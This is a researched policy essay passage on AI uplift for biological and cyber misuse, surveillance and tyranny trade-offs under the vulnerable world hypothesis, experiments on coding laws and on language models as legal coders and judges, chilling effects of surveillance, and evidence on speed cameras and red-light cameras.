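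Researchers call the improvement in a person's performance from using AI "uplift." *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who could use AI language models with novices who had only ordinary internet access. The novices answered biology questions or wrote code but did no laboratory work. AI raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to more than 17 percent. In one coding task on DNA fragments, the average score rose from 0.17 to 0.78. The two groups did about equally well on only one test, which required long written answers about viruses.

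*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest and longest randomized trial of novices doing complex biological tasks in a real laboratory. Access to AI saved participants time and attempts when they grew cells, but it did not improve their performance as broadly as the models' scores on written tests might have suggested. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any individual AI model. A video can show things that are hard to learn from text, such as how to keep a sample sterile or what healthy cells look like.

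This was reassuring, but it may already be out of date. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a study for the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the research institute RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the AI models. They found that the models had often given wrong advice, so the novices' lack of practical skill was not the only obstacle. For example, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong way to join them, while a 2026 model got both right. Only a new laboratory trial could show whether novices would succeed with the better advice.

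SecureBio scientists doubt that inexperience ever offered much protection. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), they draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. This is expert judgment, not experimental evidence, but it is relevant because even the "moderately easy" germ in Bostrom's example takes a team of five a whole year.

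The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out every step of an attack on a simulated computer network by themselves. Anthropic's Claude Mythos was the first model to complete all of these simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* (2026). Well-defended real networks are harder to attack. Experts build weaknesses into the simulated networks for models to find, the networks have no active defenders, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms.

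Other tests also show rapid progress. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of expert-level hacking exercises. No model could complete any of them before April 2025. In November 2025, the institute estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. It shortened the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, and newer models then beat that trend, as The Decoder reported. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which tested models on real software and hardware, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of hard challenges, compared with 17 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither solved any in the most difficult category.

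These results support the premise that AI can make expert attacks easy and cheap. They do not show that the attacks could devastate civilization, since breaking into one company's network is far less destructive than killing a billion people. They also provide little evidence about biological attacks, because an AI model can retry a failed attack on a computer within seconds, but someone has to do the laboratory work for a biological weapon by hand.

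Dangerous abilities also appear to spread quickly. In AISI's 2025 tests, models that anyone can download were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at cyber tasks, and the gap has since narrowed. The institute cautions that downloadable models may not match the most recent jumps as quickly. If they do, a company's filter will protect the public from each new ability for only a few months, which is roughly what Bostrom meant by a stopgap.

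### How many people would use such a weapon

Brewer (2022), in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. She distinguishes terrorists, who use violence to get something, from people who want destruction for its own sake. Governments can sometimes negotiate with terrorists but not with a cult that wants to end the world, though such groups are smaller and probably less competent. She also notes that terrible attacks already seem possible but rarely happen. Either they are harder than they look, the people who want them are not very capable, or existing precautions work better than we think.

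Bostrom replies that in a large enough population, someone will be willing to do almost anything, whether from hatred, delusion, revenge or curiosity. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if it were easy, which would be more than 8,000 people worldwide. The figure is a guess, but his argument holds with only a few such people if one attack can kill billions. Brewer's point about competence explains the past well but is less reassuring about the future, because AI could supply the competence these people lack.

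In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used its Claude models for worrying biological research, according to Gounder (2026, *Anthropic report*). Unlike the novices in the uplift studies, these users already had scientific training. A scientist can research a dangerous topic without wanting to hurt anyone, so the cases are weak evidence of how many people would use a biological weapon.

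The number of willing attackers may also depend on how governments behave. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that totalitarianism helps create such attackers. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which surveillance slowly becomes totalitarian, radicalizes more people and so increases the danger it was meant to reduce. He recommends opposing totalitarian movements and trying to deradicalize people.

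A novel is not evidence of how often this happens. Even if it happened often, the effect might be modest. In the earlier example, doubling the number of attackers from 1,000 to 2,000 would raise the chance of devastation from 50 to 55 percent. If the surveillance also stopped 99 percent of them, the chance would still fall to about 22 percent. But by the same calculation, deradicalizing half the attackers would achieve little. Ćirković's argument is more worrying if the surveillance is unreliable, since a government might then create new attackers without stopping many of the old ones.

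### Whether defenses could keep pace

Another objection is that dangerous inventions can have defenses. Vaccines, masks and better ventilation could make an engineered germ much less deadly, and none requires surveillance. Some critics want to speed up research in general, to shorten the time between the appearance of a danger and a defense against it.

The main reply is that inventing a defense is much quicker than putting it everywhere it is needed. A vaccine has to reach billions of people, while an attacker may need to release a germ only once. Computers may be easier to defend because a software fix, unlike a vaccine, can be delivered over the internet. A software company can use AI to find a flaw before criminals do and then send the fix to millions of machines.

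Bostrom's simpler answer is that an invention with an adequate defense is not a black ball, because it would not devastate civilization by default. This protects his hypothesis from the objection but leaves open whether any real technology fits the definition. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) explains that a technology's danger depends on what else exists around it. Fire is less dangerous in a city with fire engines, building codes and materials that don't burn easily. Nielsen calls the rival view, that no invention is likely to make civilization's end nearly inevitable, the Friendly World Hypothesis. He long took it for granted, but the last hundred years of science have made him doubt it.

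### Steering technology away from danger

Bostrom favors "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. For example, he would discourage work on laser enrichment of uranium, because it could make nuclear weapons easier to produce, and encourage better monitoring of disease outbreaks. But he does not think this is enough, since some defenses may always be harder to develop than the weapons they are meant to stop.

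Ćirković thinks Bostrom gives up on this approach too soon. Each technology builds on others, as in the "tech tree" of a strategy game, so scientists do not draw inventions blindly from an urn. Forecasters could map the tree, find the dangerous branches and advise researchers to avoid them. A good map could speed up the search, just as a mechanic who knows how a car fits together can often quickly find which of its thousands of parts has failed.

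Nielsen gives a reason to doubt that such a map would show every danger in time. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each covered by a thin protective layer. The inhabitants would never have seen a fire, but with a little oxygen and an intense spark, someone could start one that spread across the sand and burned everything in its path. Nielsen has not checked the chemistry in detail. If it works, the inhabitants could discover the danger only by learning the chemistry needed to start the fire. Mapping has a similar problem on Earth, since a detailed map of the most dangerous technologies is also what an attacker would most want.

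Companies may also have little reason to follow the map. Safety benefits everyone, including people who don't pay for it, so markets supply too little of it. Nielsen suggests that something like a carbon tax on dangerous AI might help. But governments have their own incentives, and many subsidize fossil fuels and other things they could tax. Restrictions may also affect the wrong people, since a company that builds civilian reactors would probably obey a ban on laser enrichment, but a government secretly building a bomb would not. Steering can still be useful if it works imperfectly. If it delays an easily made weapon by ten years, people have more time to prepare vaccines and find less intrusive ways to detect an attack.

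### The danger of lasting tyranny

The most serious objection to the Panopticon is that the people who control it could use it against everyone else. Brewer begins with the best case, in which good people run an extremely effective worldwide system that the public has chosen democratically. She thinks even this system would discourage unusual behavior and new ideas. Then she drops the assumptions one at a time. If the people in charge are bad, they can use the system to keep themselves in power. If the system misses attackers, the public may stop preparing for attacks that will still come. If some countries don't join, attackers can work from those countries.

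Requiring every country to take part would solve the last problem but make tyranny harder to escape, because nobody could flee to a freer country or learn from its laws. The system would also attract people who want power, and they could easily add protests or minor crimes to what it detects.

Bostrom replies that refusing to build such a system might not be the safest way to avoid tyranny. If an attack destroyed a city, a frightened government might set up mass surveillance within months, and that system might be more dangerous than one designed carefully in calmer times. Nielsen points out that Apple already has far more information about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about most citizens, and that companies with this much information have done surprisingly little harm. He therefore hopes that someone can design surveillance with strong guarantees of liberty. But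 Apple's record is weak evidence of what a world police force would do, because Apple can't imprison its customers and they can buy another phone.

AI may increase the risk of tyranny even if nobody builds a Panopticon. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) considers the effects of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled people at a wide range of mental tasks. It draws on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that free societies occupy a "narrow corridor" between a state that is too strong and one that is too weak. AGI could push a society out of the corridor in either direction.

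AI could make the state too strong by making surveillance cheap. Software could watch every camera continuously, whereas officers now look at recordings mainly after someone reports a crime. Bullock and colleagues think this could lead to perfect enforcement, even of minor rules. In 2022, for example, US regulators had Tesla recall self-driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty intersections. Human drivers often do this, and the police usually ignore it.

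AGI could also make the state too weak. Private groups could use it to hide their money, invent false identities and organize on a scale that governments can't control. Such a state could not stop people from making biological weapons, so Bostrom's argument for more policing would become stronger just as the state became less able to police. So neither refusing all surveillance nor accepting all of it is clearly the cautious choice.

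### Comparing catastrophe with tyranny

Invented numbers can illustrate how these risks trade off. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe this century is 5 percent without a prevention system, and the system would cut it by 80 percent, to 1 percent. If lasting tyranny is as bad as the catastrophe, the system does more harm than good if it raises the chance of tyranny by more than 4 percentage points.

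In general, the largest acceptable increase in the risk of tyranny is

t = p × r / k

where p is the chance of catastrophe without prevention, r is the share of that chance that prevention removes, and k is how bad tyranny is compared with the catastrophe.

| Chance of catastrophe without prevention | Share removed | Badness of tyranny relative to catastrophe | Largest acceptable added risk of tyranny |
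|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | Equal | 4 points |
| 1% | 80% | Equal | 0.8 points |
| 20% | 80% | Equal | 16 points |
| 5% | 20% | Equal | 1 point |
| 5% | 80% | Half as bad | 8 points |
| 5% | 80% | Twice as bad | 2 points |
| 5% | 80% | Ten times as bad | 0.4 points |

People who disagree about the Panopticon often disagree about p. If an easily made weapon that kills billions is certain to appear this century and nothing else can stop it, p is close to 100 percent, and the system could raise the risk of tyranny by almost 80 percentage points before it did more harm than good. If such a weapon has only a 1 percent chance of appearing, the limit is 0.8 percentage points.

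They may also disagree about k. A catastrophe that killed 15 percent of humanity would leave billions of survivors who could rebuild. A tyranny with perfect surveillance might never end, because it could detect every rebellion, so someone who cares a great deal about future generations might consider it much worse than the catastrophe. But people living under a tyranny are at least alive, and no dictatorship has yet proved permanent.

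The calculation leaves out the everyday harms of surveillance, such as lost privacy and false accusations. If these were as bad as a 1-point chance of catastrophe, the limit in the first row would fall from 4 points to 3. The calculation also leaves out the chance that a catastrophe leads to tyranny. If one in four catastrophes did, preventing 4 points of catastrophe would also prevent 1 point of tyranny, and the limit would rise from 4 points to 5.

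Governments have options besides the Panopticon and doing nothing. Suppose that a narrow set of measures, such as misuse filters and checks on DNA orders, would remove 20 percent of the risk of catastrophe, or 1 point, and add 0.1 points of tyranny risk, for a net gain of 0.9 points. The Panopticon would then have to add less than 3.1 points of tyranny risk to be the better choice, even though it prevents four times as much catastrophe. Nobody can measure the risk of tyranny to within 3 points, and a mistake could be very hard to undo, so there is good reason to try the narrow measures first.

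## Experiments on coding the law and on being watched

Even a narrow measure such as a misuse filter requires someone to turn a rule into software, and it monitors many people who have done nothing wrong. Researchers have run experiments on both problems. The coding experiments show that programmers must make a surprising number of decisions to encode even a speed limit. The evidence on being watched is weaker, but it suggests that some people avoid lawful reading and speech when they think the government is watching them.

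### Fifty-two programmers and a speed limit

In 2013 Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two co-authors presented "Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?", an experiment in automating a speed limit. They recorded the speed of a Toyota Prius during an hour-long commute and compiled a second dataset of realistic speed limits. Then 52 programmers, each working alone, wrote programs to find the violations and issue mock tickets. The programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and had two weeks to finish, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013).

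The researchers divided the participants into three groups. They told the first to implement "the letter of the law". They gave the third a detailed written specification, which a computer scientist and an attorney had checked, and explained it aloud. Ars Technica's quotation of the instructions seems to be missing a few words about the second group. In the printed version, this group got the written specification without the spoken explanation. It may instead have been told to follow the intent of the law, since Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) describes the choice between letter and intent as a main source of the differences.

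*Strict-ish liability?*, a Practical Ethics blog post on the experiment, reports that the number of tickets ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit. The strictest approach produced more than 500 tickets an hour, a figure Hartzog and his co-authors later cited. They add that the route had at most two police cars on any given day, and often none.

Shay and her co-authors attribute the range to legal assumptions that the programmers, who had no legal training, had to make for themselves. Some enforced every violation and others tolerated small ones. Measurement error can't explain the range, because every programmer had the same speeds and the same limits. Speeding laws also don't specify what to do with a continuous record of someone's speed, because legislators wrote them for an officer who measures a passing car once.

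Some of the range must come from the groups' different instructions, so the range overstates how much people disagree when they have the same task. The experiment also used only one car and one commute, and its participants were students who knew that nobody would have to pay.

The data also showed the car going over the limit on hilly stretches, even though the driver had set the cruise control to exactly that speed. A program that applied the letter of the law with no tolerance would have fined someone who was trying to comply. When the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, all but one said no, and she said yes only if she could build in a secret exemption for herself.

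### How three choices change the count

An invented drive shows how the choices work. The limit is 50 kilometers an hour, and the driver exceeds it four times:

- 100 seconds at 52
- 200 seconds at 57
- 150 seconds at 57, after slowing to 49 for just five seconds
- 50 seconds at 63, much later in the trip

The programmer has to choose a tolerance (how far over the limit a car can go before the program reacts) and how often to sample the speed. The programmer also has to decide whether to count repeat offenses by each reading above the threshold, each unbroken stretch above it, or each stretch with brief dips below it ignored.

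| Tolerance | Each one-second reading | Each ten-second reading | Each unbroken stretch | Each stretch, ignoring dips under ten seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 50 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 km/h | 400 | 40 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 km/h | 50 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 15 km/h | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 50 a ticket, the driver owes between 0 and 25,000, depending on the program. The choices also interact. A program that counts unbroken stretches of speeding but reads the speed only every ten seconds may miss the five-second dip and issue three tickets instead of four. A better sensor would then add a ticket for the same driving.

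All of these programs apply the correct speed limit. Ars Technica notes that most police officers allow 5 to 10 miles an hour (roughly 8 to 16 kilometers an hour) over the limit before they consider a ticket. Under that custom, this drive would produce one ticket or none if each stretch counted once. Officers already use their discretion to settle most of what the programmer has to decide.

Shay and her co-authors recommend that a legislature or police force write a detailed specification and test the software. They also suggest creating a body to set standards for such systems and opening the code to inspection. These measures would stop a contractor from quietly making policy, but officials would still have to pick a row and a column. At the conference, Hartzog said that perfect prevention worried him even more than perfect enforcement. A driver can contest a ticket based on a programmer's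 bad assumption but can't contest a speed limiter.

### Adding lawyers

The students may have needed legal help. *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) tested this with part of the US Bankruptcy Code. The researchers asked 15 teams to write a tool that would determine how the law applied to a user's circumstances. Five teams had one computer scientist, four had two, and six paired a computer scientist with an upper-level law student. The researchers recorded more than 100 hours of work.

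Most of the tools gave incorrect legal advice, including those from teams with a legal expert. They tended to make the law stricter than it is, and the participants didn't notice. Escher and colleagues say this happened because computer scientists learn to reason within a fixed set of rules, lawyers learn to weigh circumstances outside the text, and the teams had no good way to combine the two. Fifteen student teams are too few to estimate how often professionals would fail, but real systems have contained similar errors. A benefits system in Colorado asked people applying for food assistance whether they were "beggars", a word that didn't appear in any law or regulation.

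Lawyers can also disagree with one another about how to code a law. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) cites a 2021 study in which legally trained people translated parts of Australia's Copyright Act into code. Their versions diverged unless they had first agreed on the key terms.

A law can leave the answer open even when it describes a calculation. Italy's electoral law sets out how to turn votes into seats, but *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026) shows that it leaves the counting method partly open, and that competing readings, applied to the 2022 election, send different people to parliament.

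### Language models as coders and judges

*By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (Vernie and Grabmair, 2026) reports an experiment similar to the speeding one, with AI models in place of students. Nine models each turned ten provisions of EU law into decision trees, which are sets of yes-or-no conditions that lead to a legal result. A program then searched for every combination of facts on which two trees gave different answers. Of the 304 pairs of trees that overlapped enough to compare, about half disagreed in some cases. Trees that looked alike were hardly more likely to agree.

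One disagreement concerned the EU's AI Act, which bans some systems that use biometric data, such as faces, to sort people by race. The models' trees split four to four on whether the ban covers a system sold to police. Four treated the act's reference to law enforcement as a separate exception, and the other four limited the exception to lawfully acquired data. Lawyers also dispute this clause. Another disagreement arose because one model mistakenly turned a rule about the burden of proof into an extra condition.

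These results probably exaggerate how much the models would disagree in practice. Vernie and Grabmair gave them only the text of each provision, whereas a lawyer would also consult official guidance and past cases. But the method can't detect an error that all nine models share. The models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, are no longer the best available.

In other experiments, models decide cases. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The researchers varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. The human judges gave some weight to sympathy, while GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy. Posner found the same pattern in further experiments, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges'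 Compare to Human Ones?* Ignoring sympathy is welcome if sympathy is a cover for prejudice, but it could hurt the man driving his wife to the hospital, because a model that can understand his explanation may still give it no weight.

Newer models still lean this way, but they make few mistakes. *JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 256 real criminal cases from 18 countries. For each case, lawyers wrote up the court's actual judgment, a version that applied the statute regardless of circumstances, and a version based on unsupported grounds. The researchers tested models on 128 of the cases and checked which version each answer most resembled. GPT-5.6 came closest to the court's judgment in 120 cases and to the strict application of the statute in seven of the other eight. Gemma 4 31B, a smaller, downloadable model, matched the court in only about a third of cases and more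 often argued from unsupported grounds. The court's judgment isn't necessarily right, and some models may have seen reports of these cases in training, since the recordings were public.

Models also give more uniform answers than people do. Suppose an apartment bans shoes to keep the floor clean, and a guest arrives in brand-new shoes. The guest breaks the text of the rule but not its purpose. After researchers tested people's judgments about such rules, others repeated some of those studies with language models. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reviews this earlier work and reports that the models' answers correlated very closely with people's, but repeated answers from one model varied less than answers from a comparable group of people.

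Using a single model can therefore reduce the variation between officials' decisions, because every driver in the country would be judged in much the same way. But a ministry that picked one of the eight models in the AI Act example would also pick a side in a legal dispute, perhaps without knowing the dispute existed. And if the model is wrong, it will probably be wrong about everyone in the same way, whereas human errors partly cancel out.

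Hartzog and colleagues would have people review what machines decide. Baseball's automated ball-strike system, the subject of *Inside Baseball* (2026), does the opposite by keeping a human umpire but giving the algorithm the final say. This works for judging where a ball crossed the plate, which a sensor can measure better than an umpire can, but it would be a poor model for deciding whether someone had a good excuse.

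### From speeding to weapons

The designers of a misuse filter face three similar choices. They set a tolerance, which is the score at which the filter blocks a request. They decide whether it scores each message or the whole conversation, which resembles choosing how often to sample. And if a frustrated student rewords a blocked question nine times, they decide whether to record ten incidents on the account or one, which may affect whether a later reviewer sees a determined attacker or a single misunderstanding.

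Speeding is much easier to code than dangerous intent, though. Everyone in the 2013 experiment agreed on what the car had done, and the disputes were about how to count violations. No sensor measures an intention to build a weapon. Shay and her co-authors doubted that software could enforce laws that depend on culpability. Their results are a reason to expect that engineers coding a rule about dangerous intent will disagree more than the 52 programmers did, but the experiment didn't test this.

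### Experiments on people who think they are watched

A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful conduct because they fear being watched or penalized. It is hard to study because researchers have to detect what people didn't do. The cleanest method is to tell a random half of a group that someone is monitoring them.

In "Under Surveillance" (2016), the communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff did this with 255 people. Some saw a notice reminding them that the US National Security Agency (NSA) monitors citizens' online activity. All 255 then read a made-up Facebook post about American airstrikes against the Islamic State and said how willing they would be to comment on it, share it or post about the topic themselves. They also estimated what other Americans thought.

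The notice's effect depended on whether participants believed they were in the minority and whether they thought the surveillance was justified. Those who accepted the surveillance became less willing to speak when they felt outnumbered, while its firm opponents hardly changed, so no single percentage describes how much monitoring reduced speech. The result also rests on fairly small subgroups, where chance differences are common. And participants reported what they would do about an invented post, which may not match what they do on their own accounts.

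Experiments on whether pictures of eyes make people behave better have had trouble replicating. In 2006 Melissa Bateson, Daniel Nettle and Gilbert Roberts put pictures of eyes above the honesty box in a university coffee room in some weeks and pictures of flowers in others. People paid nearly three times as much for their drinks in the weeks with eyes. In 2017 Stefanie Northover and colleagues pooled more than two dozen similar experiments and found no overall increase in generosity. Keith Dear, Kevin Dutton and Elaine Fox pooled studies of antisocial behavior in 2019 and found a reduction of about 35 percent. Pictures of eyes may discourage littering or theft without making people kinder, but they are a very weak substitute for surveillance by a government that can arrest people.

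### What people read after the 2013 disclosures

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing secret documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. Millions of people learned at about the same time that the agency was collecting internet data on a large scale. This gave researchers a natural experiment on real behavior, though without a randomly chosen group that hadn't heard the news.

Jon Penney's "Chilling Effects" (2016) tracked monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects connected with terrorism, such as car bombs and the Taliban, from January 2012 to August 2014. The study fitted one trend to the months before the Snowden disclosures and another to the months after. Views had been rising, but in June 2013 they fell abruptly, by roughly 20 to 30 percent depending on the comparison, and then kept declining. Articles on less sensitive subjects showed no comparable fall.

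The sudden drop is the most convincing evidence, but other news could have contributed to it. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 had drawn attention to terrorism, and some of that interest would have faded by June anyway. The later decline is less convincing because public view counts for those years left out Wikipedia's mobile site, so a reader who switched from a laptop to a phone would no longer have been counted.

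In "Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior", first released in 2014, Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker tracked 282 Google search terms in 11 countries. Paid raters judged how likely each term was to get someone into trouble with the US government, or to embarrass them in front of people they knew. After the disclosures, Google's index of search interest fell by about 2.2 points for the terms rated most likely to cause trouble with the government. A later version with 41 countries found the largest effects for terms that were sensitive in both ways, and a fall in health searches.

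The ratings for each term make this design stronger than a simple before-and-after comparison, because a general change in how people use Google should affect harmless terms too. But Google's index measures relative interest on a scale from 0 to 100, so we can't tell from a fall of 2.2 points how many people stopped searching. The pattern also changed somewhat between versions of the paper, which is a reason not to rely heavily on any one subgroup.

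The difference between a 2-point fall in an index and a 30 percent fall in page views is large. The two studies measured different things, and people may worry more about reading a whole article on car bombs than about a quick search. But Sören Preibusch's "Privacy Behaviors After Snowden" (2015), which used data from Microsoft's browser and search engine, found that interest in privacy rose only briefly and that most people's habits hardly changed. The disclosures probably did put some people off sensitive topics, but the size of the effect is uncertain by a factor of several.

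Even a small effect could matter for misuse filters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people would ask an AI model 10 million harmless biology questions a year. If the filter wrongly blocks one in a thousand, users lose 10,000 answers. If people don't ask 2 percent of the questions because they worry about who might read them, users lose another 200,000, or 20 times as many. Some people will find the answers elsewhere, so the loss is smaller than this. But the company can't count unasked questions, and if it judges its filter only by wrongly blocked requests, it may miss most of the loss.

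None of these studies tests the claim that surveillance stops social progress. Penney's data cover about 14 months after the disclosures, whereas American opinion on marijuana took decades to shift. A fall in page views also can't show whether people would have given up the kind of private lawbreaking that preceded that shift. The studies don't show whether any of the readers who stayed away from Wikipedia were dangerous, either. Nearly all of them must have been harmless, since there are so few terrorists, but a filter's defenders are concerned with the rare exception.

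### Chatbots and the person who might be reading

People may behave differently with a chatbot than with a search engine, because a conversation feels private. In "It's Only a Computer" (2014), Gale Lucas and colleagues had people talk about their health with a virtual interviewer. They told some that a computer controlled the interviewer and others that a person did. Those who thought they were talking only to a computer were less afraid to disclose things and showed more sadness. If this carries over to modern chatbots, people could open up less when they know that staff may read the conversation.

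By contrast, Zhiping Zhang and colleagues found in a 2024 study, "It's a Fair Game", that the 19 AI chatbot users they interviewed regularly traded privacy for useful answers, often with a mistaken idea of what happened to their data. A review can't chill users who don't know about it, so publicity about police referrals might change their behavior more than the monitoring itself has.

Neither study told chatbot users that someone might review their conversations later, which is the situation AI companies have created. A company could test this without deceiving anyone. It could show all users the same policy, display it more prominently to a random half, and count how many biology and health questions each half asked over the following year.

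## Speed cameras, ignition locks and speed limiters in use

The students who automated a speed limit in 2013 fined no one, but governments have used automated enforcement to fine drivers for more than thirty years, mostly with cameras. A smaller number of laws require preventive devices such as ignition locks. Automated traffic enforcement has run longer than any other kind of automated enforcement, and its records are better because the police count crashes whether or not there is a camera nearby.

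### Whether cameras prevent crashes

Drivers slow down for speed cameras, and crashes nearby usually fall. The 2010 Cochrane review *Do speed cameras reduce road traffic crashes, injuries and deaths?* covered 35 studies. All 28 that counted crashes found fewer after cameras were installed. Reductions near the cameras ranged from 8 to 49 percent, and most were between 14 and 25 percent. The reviewers rated the studies as moderate quality at best and did not calculate an average because the methods varied so much.

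Many older studies compared crashes before and after cameras were installed. As The Conversation's *Do speed cameras really save lives?* explains, this can make cameras look more effective than they are. One reason is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually bad results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Suppose a country has 1,000 identical junctions that average four crashes a year each. By chance, about 50 of them will have eight or more crashes in a given year, and those 50 will average nearly nine. If the government puts cameras there, their average will fall by more than half the next year, to about four, even if the cameras have no effect.

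Tang (2017), in *Do Speed Cameras Save Lives?*, tried to avoid this problem by comparing sites that had just received a camera with sites that would receive one a few years later. The data covered 2,548 fixed cameras, more than 70 percent of those in Great Britain. Within 500 meters of a new camera, crashes fell by 17 to 39 percent, depending on the method, and serious injuries by 28 to 55 percent. Tang estimated that another 1,000 cameras would prevent about 1,130 crashes and 190 deaths a year.

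This design probably doesn't remove all of the regression to the mean. A British site usually qualified for a camera after several bad years, so the comparison sites were often having their worst years while crashes at the camera sites were returning to normal. When Tang added sites that met the official crash criteria but never got a camera, the estimated effect became much smaller. Tang suggests that crashes at those sites fell on their own, and concludes that including them understates the cameras' effect. But crashes at the camera sites might also have fallen on their own, which would make the smaller estimate more accurate.

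The figure for deaths is harder to believe. Tang had to leave out sites where nobody died during the study. The estimate implies that the roughly 3,500 fixed cameras in Britain in 2016 saved about 665 lives a year, compared with 1,730 road deaths in the whole United Kingdom in 2015.

The best recent evaluation comes from New York City, which installed about 2,000 speed cameras in school zones between 2014 and 2023. *Can speed cameras make streets safer?* (Stagoff-Belfort, Ben-Menachem and Beck, 2025) used the gradual rollout to compare places with and without cameras, based on records of 700,000 collisions. After a camera started operating, collisions fell by about 5 percent a month, which compounds to 30 percent over seven months. Injuries fell by 16 percent. These results apply within 900 feet of a camera, according to Rutgers University's research summary, *STUDY* (2025). They also cover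 only one city's school zones and crashes reported to the police. If the city put its first cameras where crashes had just spiked, the results share the weakness in Tang's study.

A second New York study, NYU Tandon's *NYC speed cameras take six months to change driver behavior*, found a smaller effect. It reports a 14 percent fall in crashes for more than 1,800 cameras between 2019 and 2021, when traffic dropped sharply during the pandemic and then returned. Together, the studies seem to support a reduction of between a tenth and a third near the camera.

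The effect on speeding itself is clearer, partly because researchers can measure thousands of cars a day. In San Francisco, speeding at camera sites was down 79 percent after one year, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Road Tube Data from California Automated Speed Enforcement Program Showed Decreases* (2026). Toronto provides evidence from the opposite direction. Ontario's government banned municipal speed cameras from November 14, 2025, and city staff then measured speeds at 104 of the former sites. These are the results in the City of Toronto's *Supplemental Report on the Safety Impacts of the Cancellation* (2026):

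| Speed above the limit | Share of vehicles with cameras | Share after removal |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 km/h | 18.4% | 35.7% |
| 11–15 km/h | 1.4% | 5.2% |
| 16 km/h or more | 0.6% | 2.9% |

The figure in the headline of CP24's *Drivers speeding well above posted limit has surged nearly 400 per cent* (2026) comes from the bottom row. The percentage is correct, but 97 percent of drivers still kept within 15 km/h of the limit. The province switched off every camera at once, so regression to the mean is less of a problem than in studies of new cameras. But the city had no comparison streets, so part of the change could have other causes.

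The city's data can't yet show whether the ban caused any deaths. CP24 compared the 25 fatal collisions in the six months after the ban with 16 to 21 deaths in the same months of three earlier years. It left out a fourth year, when the cameras were running and Toronto also had 25 fatal collisions. When the average is about 20 per half-year, the count will often be four or five higher or lower by chance.

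### How drivers adjust

A camera can stop most violations without making an intersection safer. Houston ran red-light cameras at 66 intersections until voters narrowly banned them in November 2010. *Criminal Deterrence when there are Offsetting Risks* (Gallagher and Fisher, 2017) used 12 years of police records to compare crashes at those intersections with crashes at similar ones elsewhere in the city.

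After the cameras were turned off, collisions between crossing cars rose by 26 percent, but all other collisions fell by 18 percent. Because those other collisions are about twice as common, total collisions fell by 3 percent, which is too small a change to distinguish from chance. Injuries did not clearly change either.

Gallagher and Fisher explain this with a version of Becker's model. A driver who sees the light turn yellow can continue and risk hitting a crossing car, or brake hard and risk being hit from behind. A near-certain fine makes braking more attractive, even when it is the more dangerous choice. Most people who run a red light also do so just after it changes, before the crossing traffic has moved, so many of the violations the cameras prevented would have hurt nobody.

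The number of recorded violations is a poor measure of safety. In the first year without cameras, Houston police issued 17,282 red-light tickets citywide, barely more than the 17,055 from a single intersection in the camera program's last fiscal year.

Streetsblog's *Crashes Doubled After Houston Banned Red Light Cameras* (2015) used police department counts to reach the opposite conclusion. Raw counts also reflect everything else that changed in the city, so Gallagher and Fisher used comparison intersections. Their study covers only one city and one offense, and can't rule out a modest benefit. In Morel's *You don't have to put on the red-light cameras* (2020), Gallagher says cities should rely less on cameras and redesign their intersections, for example as roundabouts. Morel adds that Gallagher still sees a use for cameras where crossing collisions are common year after year.

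In Queensland, Australia, some car owners seem to have adjusted to speed cameras by blaming other people for their speeding. The camera identifies a car, and the state presumes that its registered owner was driving unless the owner names someone else within 28 days. In July 2022 Queensland raised its speeding fines and increased the penalty for driving 11 or 12 km/h over the limit from one demerit point to three. A driver who reaches 12 points in three years can lose their license.

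Gauriot and Wisniewska (2026), in *Sanctions, Evasion, and Deterrence*, compared people caught shortly before and shortly after the change. Among those caught 11–12 km/h over the limit, the share who offended again fell by 4.6 percentage points, or 13 percent. They found no comparable effect where only the fine went up. The demerit points probably contributed to the drop, but they may not explain all of it, because the fine for this group also rose proportionally far more than the others, from 183 to 431 Australian dollars.

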